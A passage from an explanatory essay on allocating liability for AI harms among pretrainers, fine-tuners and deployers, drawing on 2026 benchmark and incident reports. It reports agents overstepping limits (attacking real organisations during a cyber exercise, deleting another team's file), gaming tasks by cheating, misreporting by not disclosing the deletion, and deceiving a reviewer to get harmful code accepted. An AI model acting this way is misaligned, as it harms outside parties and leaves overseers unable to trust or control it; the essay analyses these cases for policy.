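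Regulators could instead make pretrainers guard against later changes, for example by checking who their customers are, restricting what those customers may train, or leaving a margin of safety. Much of this is impractical once the weights are public. A pretrainer might also respond by banning useful modifications or keeping its customers' conversations for longer. If the rules covered only a pretrainer's own training, the pretrainer could set up a subsidiary to do the forbidden fine-tuning.

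Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties for pretrainers, and extend the duties to fine-tuners only if modified models caused enough harm. The duties would then cover only fine-tuners that had knowingly made significant changes to a regulated model's safeguards, or had other reasons to think they might have created an unacceptable risk. The fine-tuner in Case 3 would be covered if the original model was regulated, but it is unlikely to register under its real name. The one in Case 1 probably wouldn't be covered, because a lost tax refund is a much smaller harm than the weapons and cyberattacks that concern Williams and colleagues most.

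Starting with pretrainers is sensible because there are few of them to supervise, and it avoids the mistake with the worst results in Laufer's model. But if fine-tuners have no duties, they can undo what pretrainers were required to do, and only liability gives them a reason not to. The model can't represent this gap.

### How much developers differ

Making developers pay for accidents will prevent many of them only if developers can do something substantial about harmful dispositions. Recent tests suggest that they can do a great deal. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and, for each model, averaged the share of runs in which it cheated.

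*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were two closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, at 50.9 per cent. Models from the same company can also differ a lot. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

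Since every model faced the same scenarios, most of this variation must come from how developers made the models. This is good evidence that a developer can make cheating rare, but weaker evidence about who should pay, because the results don't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training or include what each developer spent. If a low rate of cheating costs billions, a deployer with a good monitoring system might still be able to prevent the harm for less money.

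Deployers can prevent some harmful behaviour simply by giving better instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed what the model must not do and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more. A deployer therefore has to test its instructions on the model it uses.

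### The July 2026 incident

A model's conduct and a tester's choices both contributed to an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs.

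In the most serious run, the agent deceived people in an attempt to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do. Blocking the internet would have prevented all 19 actions. It would also have kept the agents from downloading tools they needed, but AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI had no monitoring that could stop a run in progress, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. This is only a partial excuse for the agents' behaviour, since they also misbehaved in some runs with complete instructions.

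Anthropic could have worked on the model's disposition itself. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that the summer's incidents came partly from flawed training exercises, which the model could pass by cheating or could not pass honestly. In the spring, the company had found problems in more than a tenth of its exercises. Its reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automated checks. To test the explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems to complete its tasks and misbehaved more than the company's released models. This makes the explanation plausible, but doesn't prove that better exercises would have prevented the incident.

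Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in a simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, so Anthropic could not simply have copied a fix from a competitor.

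Anthropic could, however, have taken a much cheaper precaution before the incident. It now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, state the limits of each exercise, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor every run. Such terms might also have helped in three other incidents that Anthropic reported in July. Anthropic says a configuration error in those cases left models connected to the internet when they had been told in their instructions that they were not.

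If the reviewer had accepted the code and somebody had lost money, the tester would have been the party able to prevent the loss most cheaply. AISI (2026) now accepts that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. An ordinary customer, by contrast, gets a model with the filters on and has much less reason to expect an attack. Only the developer can make the disposition rarer for every customer at once.

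### What the costs would show

Nobody has published the figures needed to say with confidence who could prevent the harm most cheaply. Anthropic has come closest, reporting that it discarded three days of training in February after seeing signs of cheating, froze changes to its training exercises for about a month in April, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But it has not said how much money these measures cost or how many incidents they prevented, and the engineers were working on much more than the model's dispositions.

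A useful experiment would test all eight combinations of a pretrainer, a fine-tuner and a group of deployers each taking or omitting one precaution. The organisers would run the same tasks under each combination and record the losses and all the downsides of each precaution, including the money spent on it and the useful work it prevented.

They would need all eight combinations of who acts and who doesn't, because one party's precautions can replace or reinforce another's. Suppose there are 100 accidents a year without precautions, 40 if only the pretrainer acts and 30 if only the deployers do. If 25 remain when both act, adding the pretrainer's precaution to the deployers' prevents only 5 more accidents, and it may be cheaper to make the deployers alone pay. If only 2 remain, adding it prevents 28 more, so both should have a reason to act.

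Insurers could supply the rest of the evidence from their claims records, which would show how often each kind of company causes a loss, how large the losses are, and how many come from the same fault in the same model. Comparing these losses with the companies' assets would show which companies could pay without insurance.
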